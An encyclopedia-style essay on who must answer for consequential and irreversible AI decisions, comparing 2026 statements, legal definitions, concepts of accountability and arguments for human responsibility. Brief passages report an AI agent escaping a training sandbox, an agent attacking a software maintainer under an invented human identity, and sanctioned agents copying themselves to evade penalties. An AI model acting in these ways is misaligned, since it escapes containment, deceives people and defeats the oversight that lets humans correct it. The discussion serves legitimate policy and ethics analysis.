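# Human responsibility for consequential and irreversible AI decisions

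## The principle and the words needed to state it

Human responsibility for AI decisions is the principle that people must answer for what AI systems decide when the decision matters a great deal or cannot be undone. In 2026 the pope, a coalition of campaigners and one of the largest AI companies each put forward a version of it. They mean different things by it, partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

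A shopkeeper applies to a bank for a loan. A model scores the application below the bank's cut-off, and a refusal goes out within seconds without any employee reading the file. The shopkeeper wants to know why, and wants someone to correct the refusal if it was a mistake. The developer is the company that built the model and chose the data and the method. The deployer is the bank, which put the model to use, set the cut-off and let refusals go out unread. The operator is whoever works with the system at the moment of decision, perhaps a loan officer who can see the score but cannot change it. Each can say that another is responsible, because the officer followed the score on the screen, the bank relied on the developer, and the developer never saw the shopkeeper's file.

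Public offices can produce the same confusion with more at stake. Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking many actions itself, with little or no approval of each step. The agency is the agent's principal, the organisation on whose behalf it acts. The agent compares a claimant's file with tax records, finds a mismatch, closes the claim and stops the payments. By the time the claimant reaches the agency by phone, the rent may be overdue, and quite possibly nobody there knew about the claim.

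The principle is that when an AI system makes or shapes a decision that seriously affects people or cannot be undone, identifiable humans who had real influence over that decision must answer for it. This requirement becomes stricter as the stakes rise and the decision becomes harder to reverse. The principle contains three claims, and someone could accept one while rejecting another.

The basic claim is that some human must be answerable. "The system decided" cannot be the last thing the shopkeeper hears.

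The principle also requires that whoever answers for a decision had real influence over it. Otherwise a bank could satisfy it by hiring someone to take the blame. The philosophers of technology van de Poel and Sand note a common assumption that we cannot be responsible for things beyond our control, and they ask what type of control each type of responsibility requires. In the loan case, the officer had no control over the score. The bank's managers took no part in this particular refusal, but they had plenty of control over whether to use such a model and on what terms.

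The principle's last claim is that the need for human responsibility grows with how consequential and irreversible a decision is. A bad film recommendation wastes someone's evening, and nobody needs to answer for it. When a loan is wrongly refused, a person should be able to explain and correct the refusal. If the refusal closes the applicant's shop for good, correcting it afterwards is too late, so someone has to take responsibility before the decision is made.

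The requirement that someone answer for a harm can conflict with the requirement that this person had influence over it, because it may turn out that nobody had enough influence. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

### Three statements from 2026

On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour and capital in the industrial age (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The encyclical views machines as tools, and two of its numbered paragraphs state the principle. In n. 105, Leo XIV asks for responsibility to be defined at every stage. For the loan,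 that would mean naming who is responsible for choosing the data, buying the model, setting the cut-off and handling complaints, all before the first application arrives. In n. 198, he bars entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to machines.

The rules in n. 105 and n. 198 are different in kind. A bank could comply with n. 105 and still let software refuse loans, as long as everyone knew who was responsible for what. N. 198 bars machines from making a certain class of decisions, however carefully anyone has assigned responsibility for them.

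*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI. Hardin (2026) recounts in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that a coalition of faith groups, unions, and conservative and progressive organisations wrote the text over several workshops, ratified it in New Orleans and published its 33 principles on 4 March. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have now signed it. Signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, the former US national security advisor Susan Rice, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft. They agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a signature does not commit anyone to each clause. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, also used the word "spirit" in a supplementary statement, and added that nobody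 should concede that AI adoption is inevitable.

Under the declaration, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and should have the authority and capacity to understand, guide, forbid and override them. Operators should be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. This is looser than n. 198 of Leo's encyclical, which would not let a government deliberately hand an irreversible decision to a machine, because the declaration's clause on delegation leaves that choice to humans. The declaration comes closest to a flat ban on a type of decision when it demands that no AI system be designed in a way that lets it control weapons of mass destruction.

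The declaration adds legal consequences. AI must not serve as a "liability shield" for those who deploy it. It calls for developers and deployers to be liable for defects, for misrepresenting what a system can do and for inadequate safety controls, with time limits on claims that allow for harms that emerge slowly. Executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm, or for prohibited systems aimed at children. Another clause says it should be possible after any harm to find out why it happened and who is responsible. This may be the most useful clause for the shopkeeper, because a right to sue is of little use to someone who cannot find out what went wrong.

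The coalition also published a poll of 1,004 likely American voters. Eighty per cent preferred humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Seventy-two per cent thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms. The first result is weaker evidence of support for human control than it seems, because respondents chose between two packages, one of them described in terms few people would like. Nobody asked them what they would give up for human control, such as whether they would wait three weeks for a loan decision that software could make in a second.

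On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published the third statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather have no superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than one that causes humanity to lose control over its own future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the two principles they propose to other AI companies. There should be limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and these can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a company should have to show it has enough safeguards in place. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

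*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the argument that even if AI is perfectly aligned, with aims that match what people want, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If that is right, then past some level of capability no human could have the real influence needed to answer honestly for what a system decides, and the only remedy is not to build it yet. The signers of the declaration also want to hold superintelligence back, but through a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Only Altman and Brockman propose graduated limits tied to the gap between machine and human ability.

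However, as Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. OpenAI reports that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox (a closed test environment), and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That is some evidence of good faith, though the company itself decided when to pause. The statement also concerns humanity's control over its future rather than decisions like the shopkeeper's loan, so a company could follow both principles and still sell the bank a model whose refusals nobody will explain.

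### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), used a story about a sea captain to show that "responsible" has more than one meaning. The captain was responsible for the safety of the ship, drank every night of the voyage, and was responsible for the loss of the ship. "Responsible" refers first to a duty and then to a fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes prospective responsibility, such as the duties that go with a role, from retrospective responsibility, as when we blame or punish a person for something already done. Prospective responsibility means owing it to someone to see that a thing happens, while retrospective responsibility means that others may fittingly hold a person to account for what did happen. This distinction helps separate several senses of the word in the case of the loan.

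Causal responsibility concerns only what produced a past outcome. The model's score helped to produce the refusal, as did the cut-off and any typing error in the application. Software can be causally responsible just as frost can be responsible for a burst pipe. Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, calling a person morally responsible involves crediting them with certain powers and capacities, and seeing their behaviour as arising in the right way from the exercise of those powers and capacities.

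Role responsibility is a forward-looking duty that comes with a role. The bank's head of credit has the job of making sure that the model treats applicants fairly, even when nothing has gone wrong. Neglecting that duty is a common reason for blame later, but people can also be responsible for harms that their job did not require them to prevent.

Answerability means being the person others can rightly ask to give reasons for a decision and to respond to those it harmed. It concerns decisions already made and is not the same as blame. The head of credit might give the shopkeeper a good reason for the refusal, or a genuine excuse, such as a fault that no reasonable check would have caught.

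Philosophers disagree about whether answerability is the basic form of responsibility or one of several. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that moral practice involves three distinct conceptions of responsibility. Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, ties attributability to a person's character, answerability to their judgement, and accountability to their regard for others. Smith (2012), in an article with the same main title as Shoemaker's, defended a single unified account, on which being responsible for something fundamentally means being open to a demand to justify it. If Smith is right, a full justification from the bank's managers would answer everything the shopkeeper could hold against them. On Shoemaker's view, they might explain their reasoning flawlessly and still face the complaint that they had never cared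 what happened to people like the shopkeeper.

Scholars of government use "accountability" differently, to mean a relation between institutions or people. On the definition Bovens (2007) gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an actor is accountable to a forum when it must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question and judge it, and it may face consequences. In the loan case the actor is the bank, and the forum might be a court, a financial regulator or an ombudsman. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen secure redress without any formal power to punish. Consequences must be possible, but the forum need not impose any. Openness alone does not qualify, because a bank that posts its model's documentation on a website has not yet explained itself to anyone in particular who can question it.

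Answerability is the first step in this relation. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the process into reason-giving, which it calls answerability, then debate and judgement, then consequences. But a person can owe reasons even where no forum exists to demand them, so answerability and accountability are worth distinguishing. This is easy in English, but Bovens observes that French, Spanish, German, Dutch and Japanese, among others, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not yet distinguish it from "responsibility", which is awkward for a principle that people translate into many languages.

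In another article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue, a quality for which we praise organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. Altman and Brockman's commitment is accountability as a virtue. It is not yet a mechanism, because it has no one to check compliance and no penalty. Mechanisms examine conduct after the fact, but Bovens stresses that they also work through prevention and anticipation. For example, a head of credit who expects questions from a regulator has a reason to test the model beforehand.

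Liability, finally, is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer punishment, and it can exist without fault. It arises from a past harm, although lawmakers often decide in advance who will bear it, partly to make that party careful. A party can also be liable without being responsible in any other sense. For example, the bank's insurer might pay the shopkeeper in full without anyone explaining the refusal.

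### Deciding and answering for a decision

Engineers and lawyers use the image of a loop to describe a person's place in an automated process. With a human *in the loop*, the system's recommendation takes effect only if a person approves it, as when a loan officer must sign each refusal. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when the officer sees refusals go out and can recall one. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene before the decision takes effect.

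All of these terms describe who decides, or who could stop a decision. The shopkeeper cannot learn from them who must answer for it, and that is often someone else. A minister answers to parliament for decisions that officials made, and a captain answers for a course that someone else steered. In the same way, a bank's managers can answer for refusals that software produced and that they never saw, because they chose the software, set the cut-off and decided against review.

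People are just as often in the loop without real influence over the decision. An officer who has ten seconds per file, no access to the model's grounds and no authority to overrule it still formally makes the decision. This is nominal oversight, human review that exists on paper but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to change the outcome. Holding that officer responsible for the refusal would violate the requirement of real influence. Philosophers who ask when human control is good enough to ground responsibility therefore look for two conditions beyond the person's presence. Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires that some human understand the system and be in a position to bear responsibility for it.

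The statements of 2026 contain both kinds of rule. Leo's n. 198 and the declaration's clause on delegation concern who may decide, while Leo's n. 105 and the ban on liability shields concern who must answer for the decision. A bank that puts a loan officer back in the loop has met a demand about who decides, but the shopkeeper may still have nobody to ask for reasons. If the bank takes every officer out of the loop, its managers must still answer, because they chose to let the system refuse people without anyone reading their applications.

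## Which decisions count as consequential and irreversible

The principle is stricter for decisions that are more consequential and harder to reverse, so anyone who applies it needs a way to identify those decisions.

A consequential decision materially affects someone's life, liberty, health, livelihood, rights or access to essential services. An irreversible decision has effects that people cannot undo, or can undo only with a burden close to or greater than the harm. A decision can have either property without the other. A surgeon who amputates a leg because a model misread a scan has made a decision that is both consequential and irreversible. A welfare agency that closes a claim by mistake and reopens it the next morning, with full payment, has made a consequential but reversible decision. An AI agent that permanently deletes the only copy of a blurred holiday photo has made an irreversible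 decision of little consequence. When a filter puts a newsletter in the wrong folder, the error is minor and the reader can move the newsletter back.

A decision can also become irreversible without anyone noticing. If the agency takes six weeks to reopen the claim and the landlord evicts the claimant in the meantime, back payment will not restore the tenancy.

### Four lists of consequential decisions

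Legislators and companies mostly define consequential decisions by listing the areas of life in which they occur. *Annex III* of the EU AI Act lists the uses of AI that the law treats as high-risk, and the rules for them start to apply on 2 December 2027. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines "consequential decision" for decisions made from 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating "high-stakes actions" in sensitive areas without human review. Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (n. 102) gives a short list of "important and sensitive decisions".

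| Area | EU AI Act | Colorado General Assembly | OpenAI | *Magnifica Humanitas*, n. 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credit | Yes, for individuals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public services and benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Education | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Housing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insurance | Life and health only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Health care | Eligibility and emergency triage | Yes, with wide exemptions | Yes | No |
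| Policing | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Migration | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Courts and legal matters | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components | No | Yes | No |
| Reputation | No | No | Not by name | Yes |

Annex III, which also covers biometric identification and systems for influencing elections, classifies AI systems by the purpose their developers intend. Many of its entries are narrow. It lists software that rates the creditworthiness of "natural persons", which covers the shopkeeper borrowing in their own name but not a company that owns the shop. The list omits car and home insurance and private landlords' screening of tenants. It also omits medical diagnosis, because the Act deals with medical devices and other regulated products in a separate annex. The entry on infrastructure covers only "safety components", a term that the European Union's *Regulation (EU)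 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed in July. A system has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software meant solely to make a power grid run more efficiently does not have one.

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to Annex III, but only within its eight existing areas. The Commission must consider how severe a harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether those people can opt out, how much weaker their position is than the deployer's, and how easily the outcome could be corrected or reversed. These criteria come closer to explaining why a decision matters than a list of areas does. However, under the last criterion, no outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights counts as easily reversible, so it is little help in distinguishing one serious harm from another. A bank's discriminatory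 loan refusal would not count as easily reversible even if the bank withdrew it the same afternoon, and neither would an amputation.

Colorado's definition is not yet in force. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes that the state never implemented its earlier AI act and that the new one is narrower. The new act defines a consequential decision as one about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of seven domains, or one that sets terms bad enough to shut the person out. It covers software only if the software's output is more than a minor factor in such a decision and affects the outcome. The state attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January, which were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber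 of Commerce, a business lobby, for a narrower presumption about when software has this much influence.

Besides policing, courts and migration, the Colorado act leaves out advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention. Leaving out fraud prevention is a serious omission. If a bank's software wrongly flags the shopkeeper as a fraudster and freezes the account, wages and rent go unpaid, which may do more harm than a refused loan. Annex III's entry on credit also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Colorado's list includes health care, but most of the act does not apply to hospitals and health insurers governed by the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions.

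OpenAI's list is the widest. It gives twelve areas as examples and adds a general test of whether a step materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". In 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* referred to high-stakes decisions, but the new version refers to actions, including transactions and submissions. The new wording suits AI agents better, since an agent can do serious harm by sending a payment that few people would call a decision. But the policy does not define human review, so a loan officer's ten-second glance might count. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to chosen partners.

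Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets extra requirements for uses that pose an elevated risk of harm to individuals. Its earlier *Usage policy update* listed legal, financial and employment uses among them and required a human in the loop, but only where the output is consumer-facing. On that reading, the requirement might not cover a score that only a loan officer sees, even if the score decides the loan application. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarified the requirements for health and finance and added controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that journalism is no longer on the high-risk list, although an unchecked error in a news story can ruin someone's reputation.

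Leo's list is the only one of the four to mention reputation. It omits health, housing, schooling and policing, but he offers his examples as illustrations. His reason for them is that automated systems do not know mercy, forgiveness or the hope that people can change, and this applies to many decisions he does not list. A parole decision, for example, depends heavily on whether someone can change. But a bank's lawyer could not tell from n. 102 which products it covers, whereas the Colorado act at least gives the lawyer something to check.

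In these definitions, only the criterion in Article 7 depends on whether anyone can undo the decision. Leo makes reversibility the test in n. 198, but he does not define "irreversible" there.

### What makes a decision irreversible

Some effects are physically irreversible. Nobody can restore a life or a healthy kidney once it is lost, and a replica of a demolished medieval house is not the same house. Money and goodwill cannot undo these losses, so all the protection has to come before the act.

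Other effects are irreversible only in practice. If an AI agent emails a clinic's patient records to the wrong mailing list, the clinic could in theory destroy every copy, but it would never know whether it had found them all, and it couldn't make people forget what they had read. Whether a deletion can be reversed depends on preparation. A firm can restore an erased database if it has a backup, so a deployer can sometimes make a decision reversible before handing it to an AI system.

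A decision is socially irreversible when an institution can withdraw it but other people have already believed it or acted on it. Suppose software wrongly identifies a teacher as a suspect in an assault. Even if the police clear the teacher within a day and correct every file, some parents will still ask for their children to change class. An appeal can correct the official record, but most of the harm in this case comes from how other people treat the teacher.

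Finally, many small, reversible steps can add up to a result that nobody can undo. A bank lets software decide loans under 5,000 euros, then under 10,000, then under 50,000. It could reverse any of these changes within a week. After ten years, however, the officers who knew how to judge an application by hand have retired, and no one is left to train their successors. An AI agent can go through such a sequence in an afternoon. As ethical.institute's *Human Augmentation by Oversight* points out, an agent can take hundreds of actions in one task, so people cannot review each one, but reviewing none of them may be negligent. Definitions like Colorado's are especially likely to miss cumulative harm because they cover single decisions and exclude routine ones. A limit on the total, such as the number of files an agent may close in a day before a person reviews its work, would catch cumulative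 harm that a test of each action would miss.

### Why irreversibility justifies waiting

Economists worked out in 1974 why decisions that cannot be undone call for more caution, and how much more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a natural area or preserve it when the benefits of each are uncertain. Someone who preserves the area can still develop it later, after learning more, but someone who develops it cannot change course. The ability to use later information has a value, now usually called option value, and a fair comparison must subtract this value from the benefits of developing. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too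 often. Both results hold even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

Suppose the welfare agency's AI agent proposes to delete an archive of old case files. There is a 0.6 probability that nobody will ever need the files, in which case deleting them gains 100 in saved costs. There is a 0.4 probability that claimants will need them to prove what the agency owes them, in which case deletion loses 120. The expected value of deleting now is

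0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 60 − 48 = 12.

Since keeping the archive for good is worth 0, an agency that compares only these two courses will delete it. But it could also wait while an archivist finds out whether anyone needs the files. Waiting costs 5. If the files are useless, the agency deletes them and gains 100, and if they matter, it keeps them and loses nothing further. Waiting is therefore worth

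0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 5 = 55.

The agency gives up 5 to avoid an expected loss of 48, which leaves it 43 better off than if it had deleted the files immediately.

If the agency has a backup, a mistaken deletion costs only 10, the price of restoring the files. Deleting now is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, slightly more than waiting. The agency knows no more than before, but it no longer has a good reason to wait. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than 12.5, because 0.4 × 12.5 equals the 5 that waiting costs. Making a decision reversible can therefore substitute for reviewing it, and is often cheaper.

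So far the archivist has been infallible. Suppose instead that a reviewer spots the bad case only with probability *r*, though still never blocks a good one. Waiting is then worth

60 − 48(1 − *r*) − 5 = 7 + 48*r*.

Review has a higher expected payoff than the 12 from acting at once when *r*, the share of dangerous deletions the reviewer catches, is greater than 5/48, or about 0.10. A reviewer who catches one in eight is therefore worth having. If *r* is zero, as it may be under nominal oversight, the review lowers the agency's expected payoff by 5 and prevents no dangerous deletions.

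The low threshold of 0.10 depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the reviewer never blocks a good decision. If the reviewer wrongly blocks good decisions with probability *f*, waiting is worth 7 + 48*r* − 60*f*. When *f* is 0.1, the reviewer has to catch about 23% of bad decisions for waiting to be better than deleting without review. A reviewer who decides by coin toss catches half the bad decisions and blocks half the good ones, which makes waiting worth 1, far less than deleting without review. How often real reviewers make each kind of error is an empirical question.

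The other assumption is that acting without review was already worthwhile. If the loss is 1,200 instead of 120, deleting at once has an expected value of −420. Almost any reviewer improves on that, but leaving the archive alone is worth 0, and deleting after review beats that only if the reviewer catches more than about 89% of bad cases. So when a mistake would be catastrophic, a human reviewer has to be good enough to justify taking the risk at all, not just better than no reviewer. When nobody is that good, a ban like the one in n. 198 makes more sense than requiring review.

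### Objections to the idea of irreversibility

One objection is that every act is irreversible in some respect. Nobody can recover the minute spent misfiling a newsletter, and even a loan refusal that the bank corrects within the hour has already caused worry. If so, calling a decision irreversible does not show that it needs special care.

The definition here compares the cost of undoing a decision's effects with the harm, so it avoids this objection, which would be a good one if every trace of the decision had to disappear. The archive example shows why the comparison matters, since a mistake that costs 10 to put right calls for different treatment from one that costs 120. The definition still counts many trivial acts as irreversible, because undoing almost anything costs more than a trivial harm. But calling the deletion of a blurred photo irreversible has little consequence when waiting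 would avoid hardly any loss. The objection does show that irreversibility is a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how costly a reversal must be to bar a machine from acting alone, and others can challenge that choice.

A more serious objection is that failing to act can be irreversible too. A patient with sepsis may die while a committee reviews a model's recommendation. Treating delay as the cautious choice assumes that the situation will stay the same in the meantime, which is often false for an illness even if it is roughly true for an archive.

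The same arithmetic can account for this. Suppose a treatment helps with probability 0.6, for a gain of 100, and harms with probability 0.4, for a loss of 120. A test can reveal which it will do, at a loss of 5. While the doctors wait for the result, a patient whom the treatment would have helped has a probability *q* of becoming untreatable, which also counts as a loss of 120. Waiting is now worth 55 − 132*q*, and treating at once is better when *q* exceeds about 0.33. The doctors should therefore run the test if the patient is stable, but treat at once if the patient is deteriorating fast, even though the treatment may do irreversible harm.

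Option value therefore favours waiting only when waiting keeps the more valuable options open. Article 7 of the EU AI Act allows for this by requiring the Commission to also consider the size and likelihood of a system's benefits. Taken literally, a rule that a machine may never make an irreversible decision ignores those benefits. For example, some public defibrillators analyse a collapsed person's heart rhythm and deliver a shock without anyone pressing a button. Making the device wait for a doctor's approval would kill people it could have saved, and whoever imposed that rule would be responsible for their deaths.

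## Arguments that a human must answer for the decision

Machines should sometimes act without waiting for people, as a defibrillator does when it delivers a lifesaving shock without waiting for a doctor. The case for human responsibility has to allow for this. Four arguments for such responsibility appeal to punishment, moral judgement, the dignity of the people affected and the incentives of those who delegate. Some show at most that a human must answer for a decision, while others, if they succeed, show that a human must make it.

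### The argument from sanction

The best-known version of this argument is a single page, supposedly from internal IBM training in 1979. It states that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". Its origin is uncertain. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces an image of the page to a Twitter post of February 2017. The person who posted it lost the original in a flood two years later, and IBM's archivists could not find another copy. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), published on IBM's website, nonetheless credits the line to a 1979 training manual.

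The conclusion does not follow from the statement about computers alone, because that statement leaves open who may make management decisions. The argument needs a second premise, which the page omits:

1. Nobody can hold a computer accountable.
2. Only someone whom others can hold accountable may make a management decision.
3. Therefore a computer may not make one.

The premise about computers is plausible if accountability includes punishment. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) uses a definition close to Bovens's, in which the forum must be able to question the actor and sanction it. A chatbot can already give reasons on request, although they may not be what led to its decision. An AI system is harder to sanction. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can sue it, imprison it or make it feel remorse.

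The missing premise is the weak point. Shops have long used software that orders new stock when the shelves run low. Buying stock is a management decision, and nobody can punish the software, but no one objects because the shop has to pay for whatever the software orders. People seem to want a weaker premise, that *someone* be accountable for every management decision. Together with the claim about computers, this implies only that someone other than the computer must be accountable. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise argues that blaming an artificial agent cannot replace the accountability of those who create and deploy it.

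A defender of the IBM line could reply that a manager wrote the rule for ordering stock, whereas nobody writes the rule by which an AI agent closes a welfare claim. This difference makes it harder to find someone who had enough influence to answer for the decision. But that is a reason to look harder for that person, or to refuse to deploy the agent if there is none, and it does not show that only those who can be held accountable may decide.

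The best objection to the argument is that it treats punishment as an end in itself. Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable* that we punish people to improve their behaviour, and that punishment is a clumsy way to do it. We have better methods for computers. Engineers can record everything a self-driving car does, take every copy off the road and rewrite the software, none of which we could ethically do to a human driver. Masley's example is a cat that a Waymo robotaxi ran over in San Francisco. By Masley's rough estimate, human drivers kill 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many drive off before anyone can read the number plate.

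This is a good objection to the claim that computers escape correction, but people have to make the corrections. Waymo's engineers rewrite the software, and Masley thinks they have a strong incentive to do so because even minor bad publicity is expensive for the company. The example therefore already includes an accountable company, and the objection supports the weaker conclusion. Correction also helps only in future cases. If the bank fixes its model after wrongly refusing the shopkeeper, the shopkeeper still has no loan and no explanation.

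Others argue that AI systems can be sanctioned. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reason that AI agents pursue goals that require resources such as money and computing power. A court could set back an agent's goals by taking those resources away, so a competent agent would avoid conduct that led to this, whether or not it could suffer. They propose a new kind of company that AI agents would run and that others could sue in its own name.

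Penalties against an AI agent are hard to enforce. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed firm start a new one to escape its debts. Arbel and colleagues think the law can deter machines directly, and they try to prevent this kind of escape by tying the assets to the company. Yet they also require every such company to have identifiable human owners, who could be responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

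The human who should answer for a decision may be impossible to find. Nguyen and colleagues applied 20 diagnostic questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that anyone can run. They drew partly on an incident in which an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer software maintainer after the volunteer rejected its proposed change to the code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of the 20 conditions that, on their account, make accountability unachievable unless the arrangement itself changes. The weaker conclusion of the argument from sanction is therefore still demanding, because it rules out deploying agents in a way that leaves nobody to hold accountable.

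### The argument from judgement

In n. 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV bars machines from lethal and irreversible decisions because of what moral judgement requires. He argues that some decisions about people are moral judgements as well as predictions, and that making a moral judgement takes a conscience and the ability to recognise the other person as a person. A machine has neither, so it cannot make such a decision, even if it produces the same words as a judge would, and people should not hand these decisions to it.

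Several philosophers hold a view close to the premise about what judgement requires. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), cites Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who think that moral judgement requires abilities such as moral imagination, or perceiving certain facts as moral considerations, and that robots cannot have these abilities even in principle. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that appears to make an ethical choice without recognising that there was one to make.

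Susienka also argues that someone awaiting a sentence deserves a judgement about their own case, "not a report about people like me in certain limited respects". This objection to statistics has some force, since a defendant with an unusual history may have little in common with the average person in their postcode. But Susienka goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. If a treatment works for nine in ten patients with a condition, a patient with that condition has a good reason to take it. Human judges also generalise from the defendants they have already seen.

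The main objection is that conscience makes people inconsistent. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The researchers varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the AI had disregarded sympathy for the defendant, while the judges' decisions had shifted with it at the margins (recounted in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). In another test, on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute, human judges disagreed with each other and sometimes made legal or factual errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

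If two people commit the same offence and one gets a longer sentence because the judge found that person less likeable, the judge's ability to respond to people has caused an injustice.

One argument for human judgment is that judging requires more than applying rules consistently. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) supports this argument. The study compared GPT-4o and two models released in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied much less than people's, but people balanced the law against what seemed fair in the case, and the models did not. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking them to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would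 do, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people.

Posner observed that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. But the same evidence could also count against the human judges. A summary in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that their response to "legally irrelevant" factors shows either fallibility or superior wisdom, and perhaps these are the same thing. Determining which it shows would require agreement on the right decision, and lawyers disagree about that in hard cases.

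A program can be consistent and still be unfair. Susienka notes that COMPAS, a program some US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, although the company that owns it rejects many of the criticisms. A biased program can affect more people than a biased judge because it makes the same mistake in every court that uses it.

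The strength of the reply depends on whether it relies on the models' rigidity or on their lack of a conscience. The rigidity belongs to particular models, all of them now old, and developers may be able to train it away. If a later model balanced law and fairness as well as the best judges, only the claim about conscience would remain. Defenders of the argument from judgement would then have to explain what a defendant loses when a machine without a conscience reaches the decision a conscientious judge would have reached, and they could do so only by appealing to what people owe one another.

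### The argument from dignity

Susienka takes up that question directly. The argument concerns high-stakes decisions in relationships that already carry duties, such as those of a judge to a defendant, a doctor to a patient or citizens to one another:

1. Every person is entitled to recognition respect, the respect that the philosopher Stephen Darwall described as due to someone simply as a human moral agent.
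2. When someone with a duty towards a person decides something that will change that person's life, this respect requires a moral agent to bear the moral weight of the decision. That means endorsing the decision for this particular person while appreciating what it will do to their life.
3. An AI system cannot bear this weight, and an official who merely reports its output does not bear it either.
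4. So handing such decisions to AI denies people respect that they are owed.

The conclusion holds even if the AI makes no mistakes. Suppose a court's software recommends ten years in prison, and every experienced judge would have chosen the same. The prison term is correct, and the authorities can say exactly who runs the software. On Susienka's view, the defendant still has a complaint, because nobody considered this person and took responsibility for imposing those ten years.

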